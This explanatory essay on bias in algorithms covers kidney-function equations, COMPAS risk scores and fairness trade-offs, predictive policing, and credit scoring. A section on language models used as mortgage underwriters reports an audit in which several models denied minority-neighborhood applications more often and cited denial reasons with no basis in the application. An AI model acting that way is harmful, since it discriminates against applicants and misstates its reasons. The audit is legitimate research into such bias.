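Medicine has tested removing race from its formulas on a large scale. Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the rate at which the kidneys filter blood. Measuring it directly means infusing a chemical and tracking how quickly the body clears it, so laboratories usually estimate it from age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. Two standard equations also raised the estimate for Black patients, one by 21.2% and the other by 15.9%, according to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* explains that the race term was an attempt to correct for influences on creatinine other than kidney function.

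US patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant once their GFR falls below about 20. For a patient recorded as Black whose estimate would be 18 without the race term, the second equation gave 18 × 1.159 = 20.9, so the patient could not start building up time until the disease got worse.

In 2021, a task force of kidney specialists and patients recommended dropping race and using a new equation fitted without it. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that the US transplant network required this equation for assessing transplant candidates from July 27, 2022. Another rule required transplant programs to give back waiting time to Black candidates whom the old equations had delayed.

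By June 2025, transplant programs had moved 21,119 Black candidates up the list, Lapid reported for Reuters. They gained an average of 1.7 years of waiting time, according to Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*, and the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. Transplant rates for other groups did not change significantly. These figures measure the effect of restoring lost waiting time, not the effect of the new equation. Programs needed records of race to identify the candidates whom the old equations had affected.

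The new equation tends to underestimate kidney function in Black people and slightly overestimate it in everyone else, according to *CYSTATIN C*, a 2024 review. A lower estimate can bring earlier treatment and referral to a specialist. But *Development and validation of a race-agnostic computable phenotype for kidney health* says a patient may also no longer qualify as a living kidney donor, or may lose access to scans that use drugs unsuitable for people with advanced kidney disease. For other patients, an estimate that is too high can delay a diagnosis.

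The change is incomplete. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organizations called for medication decisions to use race-free estimates too. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reported in October that health systems had adopted the new equation unevenly. WHYY, a public broadcaster, reported that the American Heart Association had also removed race from a common heart-risk calculator. But The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) counted 42 risk calculators that still used race or ethnicity in March 2025.

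Measuring cystatin C, a second substance in the blood, alongside creatinine may make it unnecessary to choose between the old and new kidney equations. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, a 2026 study of patients in England, found the 2021 creatinine equation less accurate for Black people than for white people, but found no evidence of such a difference in any equation that included cystatin C. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* pooled tests of equations that use both substances and found the same average error in Black and non-Black people, although the estimate for Black people was much less certain. The old equations used race as a rough proxy for whatever made creatinine misleading, and a second blood test can correct for that more directly.

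## What has been found in criminal-justice risk scores?

Courts use risk scores to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime or miss a court date. Developers fit the scores to police and court records, which omit crimes the police never learn of and can't show what people in jail would have done if released. Researchers could check the kidney equations against direct measurements of kidney function, but nobody has a comparable measurement of crime. The best-known dispute over risk scores, however, began with a conflict between fairness measures, which even perfect records would not resolve.

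### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS, the tool Jabri studied, rates defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organization ProPublica, reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the scores of 11,757 people whom the county had assessed before trial in 2013 and 2014, then searched public records for new arrests within two years, ignoring traffic tickets. They treated any score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk, as a flag. These are the results for the Black and white defendants among the 7,214 people in the final analysis, with a new arrest as the positive outcome.

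| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (of whom rearrested) | 2,174 (1,369) | 854 (505) |
| Not flagged (of whom rearrested) | 1,522 (532) | 1,600 (461) |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Among those who were rearrested, it had failed to flag 48% of white defendants and 28% of Black defendants.

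The developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), replied that the scores were equally predictive for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) recounts that the company defended COMPAS on precision, while other critics of ProPublica defended it on calibration. By either measure, COMPAS performed roughly equally well for both groups. If anything, flagged Black defendants were slightly more likely to be rearrested than flagged white defendants.

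Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had inflated the false positive rate by counting medium scores as flags. Counting them affects the rates but doesn't explain the gap between Black and white defendants. When ProPublica counted only high scores, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely flagged.

ProPublica made a weaker argument in its *Technical Response to Northpointe*. It divided each group's true positive rate by its false positive rate, which gives 1.6 for Black defendants and 2.2 for white defendants, and inferred that among defendants with higher scores, white defendants were more likely to reoffend. Its own table contradicts this: 59% of white defendants with higher scores were rearrested, compared with 63% of Black defendants. The ratios measure how much a higher score raises the odds of rearrest, and white defendants started with lower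 odds.

### Why both sides could be right

A tool's false positive rate can be calculated from its true positive rate, its precision and the share of defendants who will be rearrested. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 defendants will be rearrested, and that the tool's true positive rate and precision are both 60%. It flags 300 of the 500 who will be rearrested. Those 300 are 60% of everyone it flags, so it also flags 200 of the 500 who won't be rearrested, a false positive rate of 40%.

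In a second group of 1,000, only 400 will be rearrested. With the same precision and true positive rate, the tool correctly flags 240 people and wrongly flags 160. But 600 people in this group won't be rearrested, so the false positive rate is 27%. Chouldechova gives the general formula:

false positive rate = base rate/(1 − base rate) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

If a tool has the same precision for two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates and true positive rates can't both match across the groups. The court could lower the first group's false positive rate to 27% at the same precision, but the tool would then flag only 40% of that group's future arrestees instead of 60%.

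But the formula doesn't determine the size of the gap. If COMPAS had flagged 72% of white reoffenders, the same share as for Black reoffenders, and its precision had stayed at 59%, its false positive rate for white defendants would have been 32%. The gap would have been 13 points instead of 21, so part of the observed gap came from the lower true positive rate for white defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, without any threshold. They considered three conditions:

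- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who will be rearrested have the same average score in both groups. Call it *x*.
- People who won't be rearrested also have the same average score in both groups. Call it *y*.

Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, *p*. That average is also *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, so *p*/(1 − *p*) = *y*/(1 − *x*) when *x* is below 1. The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be the same. The only exception is perfect prediction, where *x* is 1 and *y* is 0. Real tools are far from perfect. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in court, cites AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools.

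The theorem applies to any method of assigning scores, including a judge's private estimates. Replacing COMPAS with a person or a simpler, equally accurate formula would not remove the conflict.

Which measure matters more depends partly on what a court does with a flag. Chouldechova shows that if flagged defendants receive a harsher penalty, the gap in false positive rates leads to a gap in punishment. If a flag added 30 days in jail, Black defendants with no later arrest would have spent an average of 6.4 more days there than white defendants with no later arrest. If a flag instead leads to help, such as a place in a support program, the same gap favors the group with the higher false positive rate.

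### Problems with the COMPAS data

Researchers have used ProPublica's published COMPAS data to test hundreds of ideas about fairness, usually without checking how reporters built the dataset. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a serious mistake in it. ProPublica's records ended on April 1, 2016, so it could follow people for two years only if they were scored by April 1, 2014. It dropped people scored after that date who had no new arrest, but kept 998 who had one.

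Removing the rearrested people whom ProPublica wrongly included lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. Precision also falls, from 61% to about 52% if the overall true and false positive rates stay the same. The false positive rate doesn't change, because it depends only on people with no new arrest, whom ProPublica had handled correctly. Barenstein also found little change in the true positive rate, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

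Other faults in the data are harder to correct. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that the data don't clearly show who was detained before trial, and relays other researchers' advice not to use them to demonstrate new fairness methods. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) used the data for comparison with an earlier method, but warned that they contain no reliable record of who reoffended.

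The developer's case may also depend on how long researchers follow people. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) reanalyzed the data by time to rearrest and detected no racial disparity within risk groups over short periods. It suggests that differences in housing, employment and social support may affect reoffending over longer periods.

### Arrests as a stand-in for crimes

All these figures count arrests as a proxy for crimes. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 people in each of two groups will commit a drug offense. Police patrol the first group's neighborhoods more heavily and arrest 40% of its offenders, compared with 20% of the second's. The records then show 120 arrests per 1,000 people in the first group and 60 in the second, so a model trained on them learns risks of 12% and 6%. With a million records from each group, it would learn the same two numbers more precisely. An audit that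 used arrests as the outcome would find the model perfectly calibrated.

Arrests measure crime less accurately for some offenses than for others. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites ample evidence that minorities face a higher risk of arrest for offenses that police go looking for, such as drug and traffic offenses. Many researchers therefore prefer to test risk scores on arrests for violent crime, where police have less discretion.

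Fogliato and colleagues examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded from 2007 to 2016. Each incident involved one offender and one victim, both recorded as either Black or white. The table shows how often an incident led to an arrest.

| | White offender | Black offender |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
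| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |

For assault and robbery, arrests understate offending by Black people relative to white people, the reverse of the drug example. Much of the difference comes from where the crimes happened. Police made arrests in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis, where 89% of the offenders were Black, and in 54% in the Nashville area, where 57% were. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less.

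So a statewide model trained on these arrests would rate someone in Memphis about half as risky as an equally violent person in Nashville. Within either city, the racial bias in the label would be small. The data also omit crimes that nobody reported, and some police agencies may not have submitted every case. When Fogliato and colleagues adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the estimated effect of race changed size and even direction depending on the sample. These data therefore don't provide a single correction factor that could be applied to a risk score.

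Predicting something that depends less on policing can reduce the problem. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in studies that use missed court dates, which courts record for everyone they release. But a judge can't use a score for missed court dates to identify who is dangerous.

### Outcomes missing for detained people

A court can observe new crimes and missed hearings only among the people it releases. Like the bank's missing outcomes for applicants it turned away, this gap can bias a model even if every recorded outcome is correct.

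Suppose that groups A and B each contain 1,000 defendants with identical records, and that 28% of each group would reoffend if released. In group A, the judge detains 200 people after hearing credible evidence that they made threats. Of these, 60% would have reoffended, compared with 20% of the 800 released. In group B, the judge detains 400 people on hunches unrelated to risk, so 28% of the 600 released reoffend. A developer who has only the outcomes of released people will estimate the risk at 20% for A and 28% for B. Group B looks more dangerous because the judge detained its members without regard to risk, and more cases from the same two courts would not correct the estimates.

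Researchers can partly fill this gap when courts assign cases to judges at random. Strict and lenient judges then see similar defendants, so researchers can use the behavior of people released by lenient judges to estimate how some of those detained by strict judges would have behaved. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 bail study by Jon Kleinberg and others that used this method. For people whom even the most lenient judges detained, the researchers tried a range of assumptions about how they would have behaved. In their simulations, releasing people according to a machine-learning model could cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%, and could also reduce racial disparities.

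The simulated gains came from consistency. The judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk, and they gave too much weight to the current charge. But the simulation assumed that the model would replace the judge's decision, which courts don't allow.

### Patrols that produce the next training data

Police departments have also used models to decide where to patrol, and these models can affect their own future training data. Suppose two areas have equal crime and each records 10 offenses a month, or 12 with an extra patrol. In the first month, area 1 happens to record 11, so the model sends the extra patrol there. Area 1 then records 12 offenses a month, and the model keeps sending the patrol there. After a year, area 1 has 143 recorded offenses and area 2 has 120. The data now suggest that area 1 has more crime, but the gap began with a single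 offense, and area 2 never had the extra patrol.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested an algorithm published by PredPol, a leading vendor of predictive-policing software, in Oakland, California. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. They gave it police records of drug crime and compared the places it chose for policing with estimates of drug use from a national health survey.

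Based on the survey, drug use appeared to be spread fairly evenly across the city, but police had made about 200 times more drug arrests around West Oakland and International Boulevard than elsewhere. These areas are largely non-white and poor. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about equal. Lum and Isaac then assumed that extra patrols would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. Over the simulated year, the algorithm's estimates increasingly concentrated crime in the places it had already chosen.

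PredPol disputed the relevance of this simulation. The company told Mic that it left drug crimes out of its predictions specifically because police can enforce drug laws selectively. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect, since people usually report burglaries and car thefts themselves, wherever police patrol. But in giving that reason, PredPol also conceded that the label was the problem.

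PredPol's founders later studied Los Angeles and found that arrest rates for people of color were about the same whether software or human analysts had chosen the patrol areas (The Markup, 2021). This suggests the software was no worse than the analysts. But the analysts may have relied on the same records as the software, so similar results don't show that either was unbiased.

### What judges do with the scores

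A score affects a defendant only if it changes a decision. Judges often overrule the score, even though bail hearings leave little time to question it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) reports that these hearings last two to five minutes in large US cities.

The strongest evidence comes from a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points table with nine factors, in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges there chose between releasing people on a signature and requiring cash bail (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024). Researchers randomly decided whether the judge would see the PSA for each case.

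Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial risk score, followed its recommendation 70% of the time. They also report no significant difference in error rates between these judges and judges without the score, whether overall or by race or sex. An early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), had suggested that the PSA made judges more lenient toward women, widening an existing gap between the sexes, but found no substantial effect on racial differences.

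The trial included 1,891 cases, and about 30% had the main outcomes. If the cases were split evenly between the two arms, a simple comparison could miss a true difference of about 4 percentage points, and a comparison within one racial group could miss a larger one. So the trial could have missed a modest effect, though it rules out a large one.

Judges might not have made better decisions by following the PSA more closely, either. The same trial data indicated that its recommendations alone would have produced more false positives than the judges' decisions did. This result conflicts with the large gains in the 2018 bail simulation, but that study tested a more complex model in a different court.

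Some judges also have good reasons to overrule a score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2025 study by Angelova and others, in which a minority of the 62 judges made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. These judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to detain people with out-of-state addresses, though an out-of-state address predicted little.

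A second randomized trial of the PSA, in Utah, may help explain such choices. According to *Triage Score* (2026), the researchers recorded all the information available to judges at each decision. This makes it easier to tell whether a judge used extra evidence or acted on a hunch.

### Racial disparities after courts adopt a score

When judges override a risk tool's recommendations, racial gaps can widen even if the tool makes courts more lenient. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white defendants have the same low score. Without the tool, judges release 50 of the Black defendants and 55 of the white ones without bail. The tool recommends release for all 200, and judges now release 60 Black and 75 white defendants. More people in both groups go free, but the gap grows from 5 percentage points to 15. If the judges had followed every recommendation, there would be no gap.

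Albright (2023) found that, in real bail decisions, lenient recommendations increased the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that Virginia judges systematically departed from sentencing recommendations, and that the scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that these departures tended to lengthen Black defendants' sentences, and that the scores' influence declined over time.

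Racial disparities in detention tend to be smaller among judges who follow a risk tool's recommendations more often. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a RAND study by Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), compared judges by how often they released people whom a tool recommended for release. About 15% of judges followed these recommendations less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. The most compliant judges released over three times as many defendants as the least compliant, with no difference in recidivism and smaller racial gaps in detention. But judges who follow a tool may differ from their colleagues in other ways, so requiring reluctant judges to comply might not have the same effect.

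Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* examined 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The city's tool, which predicts whether people will return to court, recommended unconditional release in 88% of them. It did so in nearly 80% of felony cases, but judges followed that recommendation only about half the time in nonviolent cases and less than a third of the time in violent ones, according to Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025). The researchers concluded that the overrides widened racial disparities in bail. The judges may have been reacting to the seriousness of the charge, which the tool isn't meant to measure.

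The most favorable long-term evidence comes from the US federal courts, where pretrial officers use a risk tool when they advise judges. Lowenkamp, Skeem and Montoya (2024), in *Racial Disparity in Federal Pretrial Detention Recommendations*, studied 653,643 cases. In 2004, officers were 68% more likely to recommend detention for Black defendants than for white defendants, but by 2024 they were 17% more likely. The disparity rose slightly until October 2011, when officers began completing the assessment before most hearings. It then dropped and kept falling until 2014.

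The timing suggests the tool helped, but the study had no comparison group because every district belonged to the same system, so other changes around 2011 could also have contributed. Lowenkamp also helped develop the tool. Lowenkamp and colleagues cite a systematic review of 21 articles, as do Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. The review found little evidence that risk tools worsen racial disparities, but few of the studies were of high quality.

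Even if judges followed risk scores perfectly, this would remove racial gaps in detention only between defendants with the same score. In Broward County, COMPAS flagged 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants. A court that detained exactly the defendants COMPAS flagged would treat people with the same score the same way, but it would still detain Black defendants at a rate 24 percentage points higher.

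## What has been found in lending?

In 2023, US lenders turned down 16.6% of Black applicants for conventional home-purchase loans and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants, as Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) note in *Hidden in the Reasons*. A gap remains after researchers account for credit scores, income and debt, and the scores may also contribute to the disparity.

A credit score estimates how likely someone is to fall seriously behind on payments. It is based on the person's credit file, a credit bureau's record of their loans, cards and late payments. Files range from decades of borrowing to a single card. According to FinRegLab, a nonprofit research center, the most widely used models cannot score almost 30% of Black and Hispanic consumers, compared with 16% of white and Asian consumers. This gap seems to come more from what the files contain than from whether people have one.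 *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) found that about 91% of Americans have a credit report by age 30, with little difference by race.

### How a short file leads to a refusal

Suppose that in each of two groups, A and B, half the applicants have a 5% chance of default and half have a 25% chance, and that a lender accepts a risk of up to 10%. Group A's credit files are long enough for the lender to tell the two kinds of applicant apart, so it approves the safer half. Group B's files are short, and the lender misjudges 30% of each kind. Of the B applicants who look safe, 70% are safe and 30% are not, so their average risk is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 25% = 11%. The lender therefore refuses everyone in group B, including the half who are as safe as the people it approved in group A. Its 11% estimate is correct, so a calibration audit would find nothing wrong.

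With a limit of 20%, the same short files would get group B more loans. The B applicants who look risky have an average risk of 0.7 × 25% + 0.3 × 5% = 19%, so the lender would approve all of B and only half of A. Poor information moves every estimate toward the group's average, so a group loses loans if its average risk is above the lender's limit and gains loans, some of which will go bad, if it is below.

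### Judging scores for people who never got the loan

This effect is hard to measure in real data because lenders don't know whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. A lender that tests a score only on approved borrowers is testing it on people the score helped to select.

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found two ways around this problem. They linked the credit files of 50 million Americans to mortgage records and marketing data, and inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses. They then tested VantageScore 3.0, a widely used commercial credit score, on people who had applied for mortgages.

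Blattner and Nelson's simpler method used delays of at least 90 days on applicants' non-mortgage debts as a proxy for mortgage default. More than 90% of applicants, including those refused, had some other credit product, such as a card or a car loan. Within two years, 36% of refused applicants and 9.5% of approved ones were at least 90 days late on some debt. The proxy is loose. Among approved borrowers, only 35% of those who fell behind on their mortgages had such delays on other debts, and 42% of those with such delays fell behind on their mortgages.

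The other method relied on the Community Reinvestment Act, under which regulators periodically examine whether banks lend enough in poorer areas. Banks relax their standards shortly before an examination, so the extra loans go to people they would normally narrowly reject. If a bank makes 10 extra loans and has 3 extra defaults, these marginal applicants have a default risk of about 30%. For refinancing loans, Blattner and Nelson estimated this risk at 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others. If banks had held minority applicants to a stricter standard, the minority figure should have been lower. However, the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a difference of several percentage points.

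Scores were less accurate for minority and low-income applicants under both methods. With the stand-in label, the AUC for predicting default was 0.81 for minority applicants and 0.86 for others. It was 0.79 for the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes and 0.87 for everyone else.

### Would a separate model for each group help?

Blattner and Nelson trained a machine-learning model on about 365,000 applicants, 23% of them from minorities, and tested two ways to improve it. They tried a separate model for each group, which would be more accurate if credit files predicted default differently in the two groups, as test scores predicted graduation differently in the college example. They also tried reweighting the applicants in a shared model, which would help if minority applicants had too little influence on it.

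| AUC | Non-minority | Minority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 |
| A separate model for each group | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 |
| One model, groups weighted equally | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 |

Neither remedy made a noticeable difference. The separate models used mostly the same inputs in much the same way, which suggests that the relationship between a credit file and later default is similar in both groups. A shortage of minority records is also unlikely to be the cause. When Blattner and Nelson cut the non-minority training sample to the size of the minority one, the AUC for that group fell by only 0.003. In Chen and colleagues' terms, what remains is mostly noise, meaning that the inputs contain less information about minority applicants.

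The credit files support this. The commercial score had an AUC of about 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. Later defaults are also harder to predict for people who have defaulted before, and 24% of minority applicants had both a short file and a serious past default, compared with 11% of others. Differences in file length, past defaults and types of account together explained 46% of the accuracy gap for minority applicants and 53% of the gap for low-income applicants.

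The rest of the gap was concentrated among people with no recorded defaults. Blattner and Nelson suspected that some had missed payments to payday lenders, which often don't report to the main credit bureaus. But adding payday-loan records to the model did not narrow the gap. Another possibility is that minority and low-income workers have less stable incomes, which would make a first default harder to predict from any credit file.

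### How much of the approval gap comes from noisy scores?

Blattner and Nelson then simulated a mortgage market in which minority applicants' scores were as precise as everyone else's. The approval rate for minority applicants rose by 8 percentage points from 37%, which closed about half of the 17-point gap with other applicants. Nearly half of the increase came from approving people whom a fully informed lender would have approved.

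For low-income applicants, more precise scores narrowed an 18-point gap by less than 1 point, partly because they also identified risky applicants whom lenders had been approving by mistake. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including that lenders compete until they only break even and that they know how noisy each group's scores are. The simulation also left the groups' differing true default risks unchanged.

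More records of the same kind would not make the scores more precise. Lenders need new information about people with short files, but refusing them loans keeps them from building a repayment record. Blattner suggested to Stanford's business school that lenders could approve some applicants with low scores and see who repays, as some financial technology companies already do. This would supply missing outcomes and lengthen the files of people who repay. In the meantime, lenders would take losses on more defaults, and the borrowers who default would end up with worse files than before.

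However, better information might not narrow the gap in average scores. Bakker and colleagues linked credit records to census and tax data for over 25 million people, which gave them individual records of race. Many earlier researchers had to guess race from zip codes. The average score in 2020 was 719 for white people and 621 for Black people. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people fell seriously behind on a payment in the next four years, compared with 47% of white people. In this group, the score therefore understated the average risk for Black borrowers relative to white borrowers.

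They also found that among people with the same later repayment record, Black people had started with lower scores. The two results conflict in the same way as the two sides' figures on COMPAS. Blattner and Nelson's simulations show that noise alone can produce the first result when groups differ in underlying risk, because a score of 650 more often overestimates creditworthiness in the group with the higher average risk.

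Noise can't explain all of the score gap. By age 30, 73% of Black people and 36% of white people had been at least 90 days late on a bill within the previous four years, most commonly a phone, television or utility bill. Bakker and colleagues estimate that differences in income and wealth explain at most about a third of such gaps.

### Who gains when lenders adopt machine learning?

Lenders have traditionally scored applicants with logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Machine-learning models can also pick up more complicated patterns, so switching to one makes some applicants look safer and others riskier. The proportions may differ between groups.

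Suppose an old model assigns a 10% default risk to a band of applicants, half from group A and half from group B. A new model correctly divides the band into people with a 5% risk and people with a 15% risk. In group A, 60% have the lower risk, compared with 40% in group B. If lenders charge according to predicted risk, they now charge group A for an average risk of 9% and group B for 11%, instead of 10% for both. A lender that refuses anyone with a risk above 8% would have refused the whole band under the old model. Under the new one, it would approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B, so both groups would get more loans, but their approval rates would no longer be equal.

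Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, found a similar pattern when they predicted default on US mortgages with both kinds of model. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning. Approvals would probably rise in every group, but average interest rates could rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers. A flexible model might cause this by inferring race from other inputs, or by capturing the link between those inputs and default more accurately. Fuster and colleagues attributed the change mainly to the greater accuracy, so hiding race from the model more thoroughly would not have prevented most of it.

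Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, reached a more favorable conclusion. Their machine-learning model predicted default more accurately than a widely used credit score for young, low-income and minority borrowers, mostly because it handled poor data better, so these groups moved up in the ranking. Fuster and colleagues compared statistical methods and estimated what mortgages would cost, while Albanesi and Vamossy compared a new model with a commercial score and examined how borrowers ranked. Lenders could adopt a model that ranks minority borrowers more accurately and still charge many of them more.

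### Does bank-account data narrow the gap?

Bank-account data might supply some of the missing information, because it shows income, savings and regular bills, which credit files leave out. Zhao and Cochran (2025) tested this in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, a FinRegLab study with funding from JPMorgan Chase and Capital One. The study covered US consumers who opened new credit accounts in 2018 and 2019. Zhao and Cochran trained models with and without bank-account data and simulated a cautious lender that accepts applicants with a default risk of up to 3%.

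| Approval rate | Black and Hispanic | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, credit file only | 56.7% | 69.0% | 12.3 points |
| Logistic regression, with bank data | 56.7% | 69.6% | 12.9 points |
| Machine learning, credit file only | 60.2% | 71.5% | 11.3 points |
| Machine learning, with bank data | 60.7% | 71.9% | 11.2 points |

Bank-account data barely changed the racial gap with either method. Machine learning raised approvals for both groups and narrowed the gap by about 1 point at this limit. But at a 7% limit, which is more typical of subprime lenders, it left the gap slightly wider than logistic regression did.

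With machine learning, adding bank data widened the gap in approval rates between income groups. Approvals fell from 43.0% to 42.0% for people on low and moderate incomes and rose from 72.3% to 73.1% for everyone else. Some of the people newly refused would have defaulted, since the lender also approved a smaller share of the low- and moderate-income applicants who would default.

Zhao and Cochran could not test bank data on the people most likely to benefit from it, because only about 2,000 people in the data had no traditional credit score and about 3,000 more had a score but no more than two accounts. A model that used bank data alone had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.88 for one that used credit files, but a lender has nothing better for an applicant with no file. Zhao and Cochran estimate that bank account data could make it possible to score between 18 and 40 million US adults without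 robust credit histories, though it is unknown how many of them lenders would approve.

### Language models as mortgage underwriters

Lenders can also ask a language model to assess an application without training it on loan records. The model then relies on whatever associations it learned from text. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether those associations include the racial makeup of an applicant's neighborhood.

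Researchers took 8,373 real mortgage applications from 2023 in California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas. Each came from a neighborhood with a Black or Hispanic majority or with at least 30% Asian residents. The researchers copied each application and changed only the neighborhood's minority share and its income relative to the metropolitan area. The new values came from a mostly white neighborhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's own income, debts and loan were the same in both versions.

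Four small open models, which anyone can download and run, then approved or denied both versions. Three of them denied the minority-neighborhood version more often. The gap was widest in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the Hispanic-neighborhood versions and 34.0% of the white-neighborhood versions. Mistral-7B denied both versions at almost the same rate.

Agarwal and colleagues also repeated the test with three added instructions for the model: to comply with fair-lending law, to ignore neighborhood characteristics, and to act as a fair-lending examiner. The table shows how many percentage points higher the denial rate was for minority versions, averaged over 15 combinations of state and group.

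| Added instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Comply with the law | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Ignore the neighborhood | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Act as an examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

No instruction reduced the gap in all four models. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighborhood cut its gap by more than half, but the same instruction slightly widened Qwen's. Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a version of Llama with extra training on finance, did little better than the general model. Agarwal and colleagues gave every model its prompts in the same format instead of the one it was trained on, which can weaken the effect of instructions, so these results may understate what instructions can do.

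The gaps could also be quite different in size among ordinary applicants, because real lenders had denied every application in this sample. The prompt left out credit scores and savings, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighborhood.

It also stated the neighborhood's minority share outright, in a field that a lender could delete. The audit therefore tests whether models misuse racial information they are given, but it is a weak test of whether they infer race from subtler proxies such as an address. All four models are also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and lenders are more likely to use larger ones.

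The reasons for denial showed disparities that the decisions did not. The models had to choose from nine standard reasons, and Agarwal and colleagues compared these choices in pairs where a model had denied both versions. Mistral-7B, which showed almost no gap in decisions, chose an average of 3.5 reasons for the minority versions from Hispanic neighborhoods in New York and 2.6 for the white versions. It chose "other" for 51% of the minority versions and 8% of the white ones. Those figures come from fewer than 80 pairs, but Mistral chose significantly more reasons for minority versions in 12 of the 15 combinations.

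Some of the reasons had no basis in the application. Llama-3.1-8B cited inadequate collateral more often for minority versions in 13 combinations, although the loan-to-value ratio was identical. Llama-Open-Finance-8B cited credit history for 53% of minority versions from Black neighborhoods in Georgia and 46% of white versions, although the prompt contained no credit history. Most of the extra reasons were not ones the real lender had given for the same applicant, so the models don't seem to have been copying lenders' judgments.

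Instructions to be fair sometimes made the reasons less useful. When told to comply with fair-lending law, Qwen2.5-7B gave fewer specific reasons for minority versions and chose "other" more often in all 15 combinations. For Black neighborhoods in Illinois, it chose "other" in 68% of denials of minority versions and 42% of denials of white versions. US lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal, and an applicant given only "other" as a reason can't know what to correct or dispute.

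## What has been found in healthcare?

Hospitals use scores to decide who gets extra care, and image models to help detect disease. Bias is easier to check in these tools than in those used by courts and lenders, because blood tests and other measurements can show how ill people are, regardless of their treatment records. Comparing one algorithm's scores with such measurements exposed a serious flaw, even though its predictions were accurate for both Black and white patients.

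### Health spending as a stand-in for health need

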